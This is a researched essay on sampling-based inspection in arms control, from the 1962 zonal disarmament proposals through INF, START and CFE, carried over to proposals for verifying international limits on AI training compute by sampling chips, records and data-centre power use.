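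Wiesner did not state the size of the warheads in this example, but he had said earlier that a five-megaton bomb produced the same pressure about 0.7 miles away. On the usual assumption about how missiles scatter around a target, a missile with that warhead would have a 29 per cent chance of destroying a shelter, and the attacker would need about 1,760 missiles to leave an average of ten shelters intact. His figure of 1,000 therefore looks low for that warhead, and a higher figure would make his case stronger. But if the median miss is half a mile, the attacker would need about 440, and one allowed 200 missiles would have to hide only 240. Wiesner warned that such estimates depended heavily on missile accuracy, which was hard to determine and would change as missiles developed.

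Nuclear warheads worried him more than missiles. He reported that physical methods of estimating past production left an uncertainty of 50 to 500 large weapons, although more research might narrow it. Inspecting a sample of zones was unlikely to resolve that uncertainty, since warheads are much easier to hide than the missiles that carry them. He therefore felt "strongly the need to retain a small nuclear deterrent force" at least until governments had considerable confidence in the inspectors.

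## From zones to sampled sites in later arms control

The United States never withdrew its zonal clause. Dean and Godber argued for it in Geneva in the spring of 1962 and Thompson in Moscow that July, but by the following spring the conference was busy with a nuclear test ban. *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968), which began as a contract study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, still treated progressive zonal inspection as part of the American position. It found the two governments as divided as ever over retained weapons, except that Moscow would now let inspectors examine missiles at their launching pads if each side kept only a few, as Gromyko had proposed. Inspectors could then have counted the declared missiles, but they could not have looked for others.

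### The turn to partial measures

The argument over sampling moved to the test-ban talks. On a seismograph, an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake, so the West wanted to visit the sites of some tremors it could not identify. Washington had come down to seven visits a year, and Moscow offered two or three.

In April 1963 Stelle, the American delegate, said the United States had once asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year when it expected 70 to 100 unidentified large tremors, or roughly one visit for every five. It now wanted to cover smaller explosions too, and expected as many as 150 unidentified tremors in an average year (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1963)). If inspectors picked seven of 150 at random, they would have a 5 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test, or a 2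 per cent chance if they picked three.

Inspectors would not have picked tremors to inspect at random, though. The Communist delegates quoted Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had said that only about a dozen large tremors a year looked really suspicious. Seven visits would cover more than half of those, and three would cover a quarter. Stelle replied that Humphrey's dozen left out the smaller tremors, which the proposed treaty would also cover. The Czechoslovak delegate, Kurka, considered the number of inspections a political question and refused to discuss how they would work until the West had agreed on a number.

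They never agreed. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance, but they did not ban tests underground. The treaty, which is still in force, provides for no inspectors.

Khrushchev welcomed the new approach. In a New Year's statement for 1964, which a delegate read into the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, he proposed to limit the arms race "step by step" to prepare for general disarmament. The United States did not withdraw its plan, but by the end of 1963 its attention had shifted to single measures. *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (2025), the agency's internal history of the Johnson years, which went online long afterwards, describes the change.

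This shift removed the programme that the zones were meant to verify, but it does not fully explain why the zones disappeared. Wainhouse and colleagues pointed out that many of the partial measures came directly from Stage I. Negotiators could have applied zones to a 30 per cent cut in missiles alone, but they chose measures partly because these needed little inspection. When President Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers in January 1964, Foster recommended it, arguing that it would need less inspection than cutting all major weapons.

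Under the freeze, inspectors would mainly have watched the factories that each side declared, with a limited number of visits elsewhere. By June officials had still not decided whether these spot inspections also needed aerial surveillance, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions*. Wainhouse and colleagues estimated that inspecting 100 plants in one country would take between 755 and 1,970 people, depending on the number of shifts and on who supplied the drivers and interpreters. The upper figure is close to the 2,000 that Foster had mentioned to Kennedy for the early phase of a zonal system.

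The agency's own research also led it to rely less on inspectors. Its early studies assumed that inspection would have to work without help from national intelligence, and they repeatedly produced designs so intrusive that no government seemed likely to accept them. Later studies relied more on what each side could find out for itself. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, said that an agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons might have to depend on such unilateral means.

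General disarmament also had a problem that better zones would not have solved. A study the agency commissioned from Johns Hopkins University found that the American plan lacked adequate machinery for protecting national interests in a troubled world. The agency says this finding helped reinforce its decision to concentrate on smaller measures.

### Field tests in Texas and on Salisbury Plain

The Inspection Study Group had wanted inspectors to test their methods in the field, and in 1962 the agency and the Defense Department set up Project CLOUD GAP to run such tests. None of the tests that the agency's history describes covered the whole zonal procedure, but several covered parts of it.

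The first began at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 1963. Four-man teams spent five months counting the armoured vehicles on the base, with considerable freedom to move around. In 1966 other teams made intermittent visits to five army installations. A test of air force inspection covered four air bases and twelve other airfields, and included visits to undeclared sites.

The closest thing to a test of sealing a zone took place in spring 1964, when observers watched a large troop movement from seven ground posts, from the air and along an "arbitrary border". But the army was moving openly, in good conditions, before a major exercise, so the test could not show whether the same observers would have noticed 20 missiles leaving a zone at night.

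From June to September 1968, American and British teams inspected an area around Salisbury Plain in southern England. The exercise, called First Look, assumed a treaty limiting land and air forces. Several inspection systems, combining ground observers, aircraft and unmanned sensors, each searched the entire area independently. *Eagle eyes look for illegal arms* (Horeb, 1968), published in the American forces' newspaper Stars and Stripes, reported that a small squad with cameras, binoculars and infrared detectors could do the work of an army of inspectors. The British minister Fred Mulley was more cautious, telling the Commons in October that analysts were still working on the results and that it was too soon to draw conclusions (Hansard, 1968).

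Even if the test had fully succeeded, its results would have been hard to apply to the Soviet Union. The test area covered 2,000 square miles, or about 5,200 square kilometres. If the Soviet Union had been divided into 100 zones, the average zone would have been 43 times as large.

### Satellites and the SALT agreements

By the time the two governments began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, satellites could photograph the whole of both countries. The agreements they signed in Moscow in May 1972 relied on "national technical means" (satellites, radars and listening posts) for verification and did not require either side to admit inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately hide its weapons from them.

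Satellites partly solved the problem of retained weapons. They could see the missile silos a treaty allowed as well as those it abolished, so from the first day the Americans could count what the Soviet Union kept. Thompson had told Khrushchev in 1962 that secrecy was a wasting asset, and this proved true of large fixed objects.

The method also determined what the two sides could limit. They counted silos and submarine launch tubes, because satellites could photograph them, and left spare missiles in warehouses uncounted. They could not count the warheads on each missile either, and both sides kept adding more.

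None of the SALT limits remains in force. The five-year agreement on offensive missiles expired in 1977. The SALT II treaty of 1979 never took effect. Both governments said they would respect it, but President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002.

### Twenty visits a year under the INF treaty

On-site inspection returned in the 1980s, when negotiators had to deal with missiles on trucks. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* (2021), an American study written while that treaty was still a proposal, noted that most American proposals since the war had included inspection but very few final treaties had allowed it, because it was so intrusive. The study examined how inspectors could help satellites verify a freeze on some of the shorter-range Soviet missiles.

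The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, went further. The two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had eliminated 2,692 by 1991. When they signed, they exchanged lists of every base, depot and factory connected with these missiles, giving each site's coordinates and the number of missiles and launchers there. Inspectors visited the listed sites soon after the treaty took effect to check the figures, and they watched the missiles being destroyed.

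After that, each side had a yearly quota of short-notice inspections. It could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, 185 in all. An American inspection in the Soviet Union went like this:

1. At least 16 hours before landing, the Americans announced that a team of up to ten was coming to an agreed airport. They did not say which base it would visit.
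2. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team named a base on the list.
3. Within an hour, the Soviet side had to stop any missile, launcher or other equipment covered by the treaty from leaving that base.
4. Soviet escorts had to bring the team there within nine hours of its naming the base.
5. The team had 24 hours to search, with up to eight more by agreement, and could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

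The steps closely follow the 1962 plan, including the ban on movement once the other side had made its choice. But a missile base has a fence and a few gates, while the boundary of a Soviet zone would have been about 1,900 kilometres long. The host country could close a base with a telephone call, and ten inspectors could search it in a day.

The Soviet Union also let the Americans choose the base. Khrushchev had feared that they would use such a choice to find all his rockets, but by 1987 the list already gave the locations, so the Americans were choosing only which of the listed figures to check. In 1962 the choice of a zone would have determined which missiles' locations were revealed.

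Several things had made it easier for the Soviet Union to disclose the sites. Satellites had already found most of them, Gorbachev was opening his country in other ways, and the INF missiles were going to be destroyed anyway. The Soviet Union also had many other missiles in hardened silos and on submarines at sea, so a list of the INF bases would not have helped an attacker disarm it.

In 1987 the United States asked for the right to inspect suspicious places that were not on the list. It dropped the demand that August, after Moscow had signalled that it would accept it. American officials did not want Soviet inspectors at intelligence sites and private factories. Finkelstein had predicted in 1962 that even an open society might object to such inspections.

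### START, CFE and the return of small areas

The START I treaty of 1991, on long-range nuclear weapons, used the same pattern of complete declarations and quotas. So did its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten of these were at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it so that they could count the warheads. The 1962 plan had the same sequence of declaration, choice and inspection, but on a much larger scale.

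The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. States had to report the location and equipment of each unit, which the treaty called an "object of verification". In a normal year after the reductions, a state had to accept a number of inspections equal to 15 per cent of its objects of verification. A state with 200 units would therefore have to accept up to 30 inspections. If one unit was hiding extra tanks and inspectors chose 30 units at random, they would have a 15 per cent chance of catching it that year.

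| Treaty | What inspectors sampled | Short-notice inspections a year | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Listed missile bases and depots | 20, later 15, then 10 | Ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019 |
| START I | Listed bases, and warheads on chosen missiles | 15 to check data, 10 to count warheads | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | Listed bases, and warheads on a chosen missile | 18 | Russia suspended it in February 2023; expired in February 2026 |
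| CFE | Reported military units, and small areas on challenge | 15 per cent of reported units in a normal year | Russia withdrew in November 2023; NATO members suspended it |

The CFE treaty also allowed some inspections of undeclared land. An inspecting state could use part of its quota to inspect an area of up to 65 square kilometres, no more than 16 kilometres across, anywhere in the territory the treaty covered. The host could refuse but then had to offer all reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty.

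These areas were like the 1962 zones, but far too small for random sampling to work. It would take about 4,800 of them to cover Poland, so an inspector who picked one at random would have almost no chance of finding a hidden tank park. The right to inspect them was useful only to a government that already suspected something, perhaps from a satellite photograph. The random draw proposed in 1962 could have turned up a secret base that nobody suspected, whereas finding one under the later treaties depended almost entirely on intelligence.

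The quotas tested only whether the figures for declared places were true. Suppose a state lists 100 bases and hides missiles at one of them. Inspecting 20 of the bases at random in a year gives a 20 per cent chance of finding the missiles. If the state hides them in an unlisted forest instead, visits to listed bases cannot find them. The negotiators accepted this because they thought satellites would probably detect the roads, fences and regular traffic of a forest base large enough to matter.

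The change was a sensible trade-off for governments with good satellites. Sur (1992), in *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments*, described verification as having become "a sort of obligatory part" of any disarmament negotiation, which it had not been at Geneva in 1962. The procedures have also lasted longer than most of the treaties. In the *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) adapted procedures from CFE and New START to an imagined agreement that removed nuclear weapons from storage sites at military bases. The inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that the objects they found were not nuclear.

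### A sealed declaration opened entry by entry

Declaring every site at the start works when the other side already knows most of them, or when the weapons can survive an attack. Neither is true of North Korea, which has few weapons and much weaker defences than the United States. In the 2018 talks it resisted handing over a list of its nuclear sites. Tarabanov had given the underlying reason in 1962, when he said that inspection would give an aggressor its targets.

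Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way round this in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), with North Korea as their main example. A state would hand over a complete declaration on the first day, in a form that nobody else could read. As political negotiations advanced, it would reveal the entries one by one for inspectors to check.

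The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which does the job of a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the state writes an entry for each site, listing its coordinates and contents. It adds a long random number to each entry and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters called a digest. The state hands over the digests and keeps the entries.

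Nobody can work out an entry from its digest, and the state cannot later substitute a different entry, because it cannot find another that produces the same digest. The random number prevents guessing. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, or 12 million squares of 100 metres a side. Without the random number, someone who knew the format could try every square with every number of warheads from 0 to 100. That is about 1.2 billion combinations, which a computer could test in minutes. A long random number makes the combinations too numerous to try.

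A list of 24 digests would still reveal that there were 24 sites. The state could hide the count by listing an agreed number of entries, say 100, and marking 76 of them as blank before hashing, since a blank entry's digest looks like any other.

The inspectors then select a slot, say number 17. If the state has shuffled its entries, the choice is effectively random. American officials might know where a missile base is but not which slot it is in. In the earlier example of 80 Soviet launchers, the Americans could no longer have picked out the eight zones that held them, or even have known that there were eight.

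To open slot 17, the state hands over the entry and its random number. The inspectors run the hash function on them and compare the result with the digest they received on the first day. If the two match, this is the original entry. If the state had changed "ten missiles" to "fifteen", the digest would be completely different.

Inspectors still have to travel to the coordinates and count, because a mathematical match doesn't show whether the missiles are there. They have to arrive quickly, since the state knows which entry it has just opened and could move something. Entries also go out of date when a state legitimately moves missiles, so it would have to commit to a new declaration from time to time, as the 1962 outline required at the start of each step.

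The sealed declaration hides the zone totals that were disclosed at the start under the 1962 plan. Hiding them would have suited Khrushchev if he was concealing how few missiles he had, but it would not have worked for long. If the first 30 slots contained 24 launchers, the Americans could estimate that all 100 held about 80.

The other side needs to know the total to check a percentage cut. Under a sealed declaration, inspectors would have to open every slot to learn it, or the state would have to reveal it early and give up part of what it was hiding. The method therefore suits a staged agreement to open and dismantle particular sites better than one that cuts everything by a percentage.

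It also cannot make a state list everything. If North Korea left out an enrichment plant, all its entries would still open correctly and every count would match. Once somebody suspected the plant, the commitment would help, because the United States could name the place and ask North Korea to open its entry, and North Korea could not add a missing entry afterwards. But somebody would have to find the plant first, and a blind search of slots would never find it, because an undeclared site has no slot. A zonal search could have found it, since the 1962 plan put every square kilometre of a country in some zone.

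## Sampling in proposals for inspecting AI data centres

Researchers who want governments to limit AI development have also proposed sampling, though most would sample computer chips instead of territory. Developers train a large AI model by running data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The usual measure of a training run is its compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

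An agreement could limit the compute in a training run, the number of chips in one place, or both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, November 2025) contains a draft that does both. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. These limits are low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute that the draft would allow.

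Inspectors could not look at every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. But a forbidden training run uses many chips at once, and inspectors need to find evidence of it on only one.

### Sites, halls, racks, chips and records

A data centre has halls full of racks, and each rack holds servers containing several chips. Inspectors could sample halls, racks, servers or chips, or the owner's records of what the chips have done.

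| Unit drawn | What inspectors can check | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Whether the data centre exists, how many chips it holds, how much power it uses | What the chips are computing |
| Hall | The number of racks and the cables between them | Whether the chips are genuine |
| Rack | Missing or added equipment, and signs of tampering | What the chips computed, unless they keep logs |
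| Chip | The serial number, tampering, and any log stored on the chip | What other chips were doing |
| Record of a job | Whether running part of the job again gives the declared result | Whether the chips also did work that nobody recorded |

Site visits need the least new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that the chips stayed there.

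The cables in a hall matter because chips need fast connections to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still use a finished model to answer users' questions, which is called inference, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any of the owner's code.

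Records can cover every hour the chips have worked. A data centre would keep a register of its jobs and show that these jobs left too few spare chip-hours for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would then rerun parts of some jobs to check whether the register was accurate.

Inspectors would have to select jobs for checking in proportion to the chip-hours they used. A register of 10,000 jobs might contain one false entry that accounts for 1 per cent of all chip-hours. If inspectors drew 300 entries with equal chances, they would have a 3 per cent chance of picking the false one. If they instead drew 300 chip-hours at random and checked the jobs that used them, the chance would be 95 per cent.

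The owner might also try to rewrite its records before an inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier could later ask the owner to show that its declared jobs matched that traffic.

### Shavit's chip inspections

The idea of sampling chips goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit cited the random inspections of Russian missiles under the START treaties as a precedent.

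In this scheme, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would occasionally freeze the chip and copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It would also keep a hash of the copy for inspectors to find. The firmware would make these copies at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand.

The owner would have to keep a transcript of every training run, recording its data, settings and intermediate weights. When inspectors found a hash of a model's weights on a chip, the owner would have to produce the transcript of a run that led to those weights. The two sides would check the transcript together, and inspectors could then see whether the run had broken the rules.

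Inspectors would draw chips at random from a list of all the owner's chips. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner still had it and had not secretly resold it. They would then read the log and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its security features, but expected most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. An owner who did not want inspectors inside its data centre could remove the storage devices and send the chips to a neutral site.

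Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

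Parts of the scheme depended on unsolved problems. Inspectors would have to verify a transcript without seeing the owner's secret data or repeating the whole training run. The firmware also could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips the owner let them monitor.

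### How many chips to inspect

If an owner has altered a share *f* of its chips, a chip drawn at random is unaltered with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* draws all miss the altered chips is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For inspectors to have a probability *P* of finding at least one, they need a sample of:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, an inspector needs to sample 299 chips if the owner has altered 1 per cent of them, and 2,995 if it has altered 0.1 per cent.

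This formula is an approximation for large fleets and does not include the fleet's size. The exact method used earlier for zones gives a sample of 258 chips for a fleet of 1,000 with ten altered chips, 294 for a fleet of 10,000 with 100, and 299 for a fleet of a million with 10,000. Removing a few hundred chips from a large fleet hardly changes the share of altered chips among the rest, so each draw has almost the same chance of finding one.

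However, this is true only if the altered share stays the same, and an agreement would normally limit the size of a training run, not the share of chips it uses. The same forbidden run uses a smaller share of a larger fleet. In Shavit's estimates, a run of about 10^25 FLOP requires 771 inspections a year for an owner with 100,000 H100s, but 77,200 for one with ten million. Several owners could exploit this by each lending a few chips to a shared run. Shavit's answer was to treat all the world's chips as one fleet, which would take many more inspections and probably be practical only for the largest runs.

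The limit in the 2025 draft agreement would be much harder to police this way. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days if they ran continuously. Just 32 chips could do it in a year. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 32, inspectors would have to examine about 9,000 of the 100,000 chips during that year. If the 32 could be anywhere among 20.2 million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 1.8 million, which would take 1,800 inspectors at Shavit's rate.

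The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they see. If they noticed only half, they would need to check 598 chips instead of 299. A recent American criminal case shows how an owner might fool them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works, and suggest having a chip prove its identity with its built-in secret cryptographic key.

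Finally, the list of chips has to be complete. Inspectors can't sample a chip that its owner has left off the list, just as visits to listed missile bases could not find missiles hidden elsewhere.

### What inspectors could do now

Belfield was more cautious than Shavit about how soon inspectors could start. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international AI agency, with data-centre inspections starting only in the last of five phases. He noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency's model inspection agreement came about thirteen years after the agency's founding. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, looking for signs of tampering with their remote monitoring features. Separately, auditors could check random entries in an international register of chips to catch smuggling. They would not need to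 check every entry, because a data centre capable of training the most advanced models needs so many chips that a random audit would probably find some evidence.

Scher and Thiergart agreed that most methods were not ready, and thought the vast majority needed years of research. They saw physical access as a substitute for secure hardware, because inspectors who can walk into a data centre and count chips need such hardware less. They also thought engineers could, in under two years, design and test one version of a tamper-resistant device that sits beside each chip. The device could then be fitted to existing chips.

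*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips. It proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judged the methods that rely on people closest to ready, though their effectiveness is uncertain. A determined state could probably get round the technical methods until research has advanced considerably.

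By April 2026 this had not changed much. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and found that those most needed to verify a treaty, such as a meter inside the chip that counts its operations, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If they had started in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

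The most practical form of chip sampling comes from export control. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export rules, could introduce within about a year. They rated on-site inspections, including serial-number checks on a random sample of chips, as established and highly effective but invasive. They also proposed "random return requests", which they rated as new but highly effective. The bureau would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip smuggled abroad would be hard to bring back in time.

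Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would not disrupt data centres much, because operators already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 chips, they replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, operators of a fleet of 100,000 would replace about 450 a year, more than the 299 that inspectors would request to detect a 1 per cent diversion. Operators of a fleet of 2,000 would replace only about nine a year, so a request for nearly 300 would be a serious interruption.

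The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips in monitored facilities instead of relying on occasional samples, at least until secure monitoring hardware was available. This is reasonable because someone could break the rules with only 32 chips. Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

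### Chips that nobody has listed

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part to fail as dangerous models came to need less compute. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would remain feasible for longer, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and each chip can be followed from the factory.

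They used Epoch's count to show how incomplete a list might be today. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large facilities, and could place just 15 per cent of all the chips in particular ones. A government with intelligence agencies and legal powers should be able to do better.

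According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Someone could therefore break the agreement many times a year using a data centre just small enough for satellites to miss.

Better devices at the declared sites would not solve this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting secure monitoring devices in selected data centres, but acknowledges that they provide no evidence about others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that developers could use a secret data centre both to improve their algorithms and to train with them.

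Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret buildings. This should work for new chips, but for the millions already sold, inspectors would have to start with whatever the owners declared.

### Trade secrets and staff

Companies would object to inspectors who could learn their training methods. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He would therefore limit inspections to the largest clusters.

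A check for tampering reveals little about the owner's work, but re-running a job is much more sensitive, because inspectors need the model, data and code. Scher and Thiergart would re-run jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order". The evidence that inspectors could get most easily would therefore be the least informative about how the chips were used.

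Staffing is a more immediate problem for export inspectors. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully cover its needs. They suggest letting accredited private auditors do many of the checks and reserving visits for high-risk exports. Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year is about four a working day, which is plausible if owners bring the chips to a central place but less so if inspectors must travel to each one.

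### Telling training from permitted work

Inspectors can find a genuine, unaltered chip and still not know whether it has been training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. In 2026, researchers tested several ways of telling these activities apart, mostly by measuring electricity use.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported the most recent trial on 24 November. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He gave software recordings of only the permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows containing training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of permitted inference, usually within about three seconds.

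This improved on two earlier tests that Kimpson describes, both of which trained software on examples of forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp's software identified AI training with 97 per cent accuracy, but detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for some disguises it had not seen before. A second check recovered most of the loss. Rahman and Tajdari's software reached 98 per cent accuracy, but detection fell to 43 per cent for some unfamiliar disguises.

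Kimpson's method has its own weakness, because inspectors have to record the permitted work on the owner's chip, and the owner could add training to the recording. The software sets its alarm level so that 5 per cent of one such recording would exceed it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording, the alarm level rose so far that the software missed every window in one run of hidden training. The software raised no extra false alarms and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who checked only those two things would have found nothing wrong.

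False alarms would also take up inspectors' time. Kimpson's software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if 299 sampled chips each raised them that often, inspectors would have about 34 an hour to investigate. The trial also used only one chip and a small model, and did not test the detector against an owner who kept adjusting its disguise to evade it.

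Inspectors could avoid having to choose which chips to check by metering the power use of the whole building. During large training runs, thousands of chips work in step, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. Six months earlier, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for this kind of detection.

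Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only varying the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts worked. At its strongest, this method hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, the method also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model.

These results concern whether training is taking place, but inspectors may also need to know how much computing an owner could have hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computing from a record of power use, but treats as an open question how tightly power sensors can constrain an owner who tries to deceive them.

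## How the zonal scheme would fit AI data centres

No published plan appears to apply the 1962 scheme to AI. The nearest match, the "verification zone inspections" proposed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is similar only in name. CSET's zones are parts of a system's software, such as the part that controls the use of force. Inspectors would examine only those parts, to confirm that no AI could control them.

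Other plans proceed in steps without dividing up territory. Belfield proposed five phases for an international AI agency, and Scher and colleagues describe a staged build-up for their draft agreement.

### An invented agreement between two states

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the compute in any single training run. The limit starts at 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times Belfield's figure for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. It then falls tenfold each year until it reaches 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

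Each state divides its whole territory into 20 zones. At the start of each year it lists its data centres and declares how many chips each zone holds, without giving addresses. Five new zones open to inspection each year and then stay open. When a zone opens, the state hands over the addresses and the chips' serial numbers, and inspectors count the chips.

One of the two states has 40 data centres with 900,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. Four large sites have 135,000 chips each, 60 per cent of the total, and the other 36 have 10,000 each. Each zone contains two sites, at most one of them large.

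| Year | Largest permitted run (FLOP) | Zones open | Chips in open zones if the rival chooses | Chips in open zones on average in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 | 5 | 600,000 | 225,000 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 10 | 700,000 | 450,000 |
| 3 | 10^25 | 15 | 800,000 | 675,000 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 20 | 900,000 | 900,000 |

A rival that chooses the zones can send its inspectors to all four large sites in the first year, much as the Americans could have found every Soviet launcher in the earlier example. If the zones are drawn at random, there is a 28 per cent chance that inspectors see none of the large sites that year.

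### Buildings that anyone can find

Khrushchev objected to the zones because they could reveal where his rocket bases were. The owner of a large data centre has much less to lose, because the locations of many such sites are already public. Epoch AI publishes a list of them, compiled from satellite images, building permits and similar sources. In late November 2026 the list had 99 entries with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts and the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

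The five largest sites had 28 per cent of the power on Epoch AI's list. The invented state is more concentrated, though a country with fewer data centres than the United States could resemble it. Ownership is more concentrated than location. According to Epoch, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

An outsider can find a data centre without knowing how many chips are in it. Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. If the same uncertainty applied to chips, a site with 135,000 chips could appear to have between 96,000 and 189,000. A state could therefore add tens of thousands of undeclared chips to a known site without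 being noticed, so inspectors would still have a reason to go in and count.

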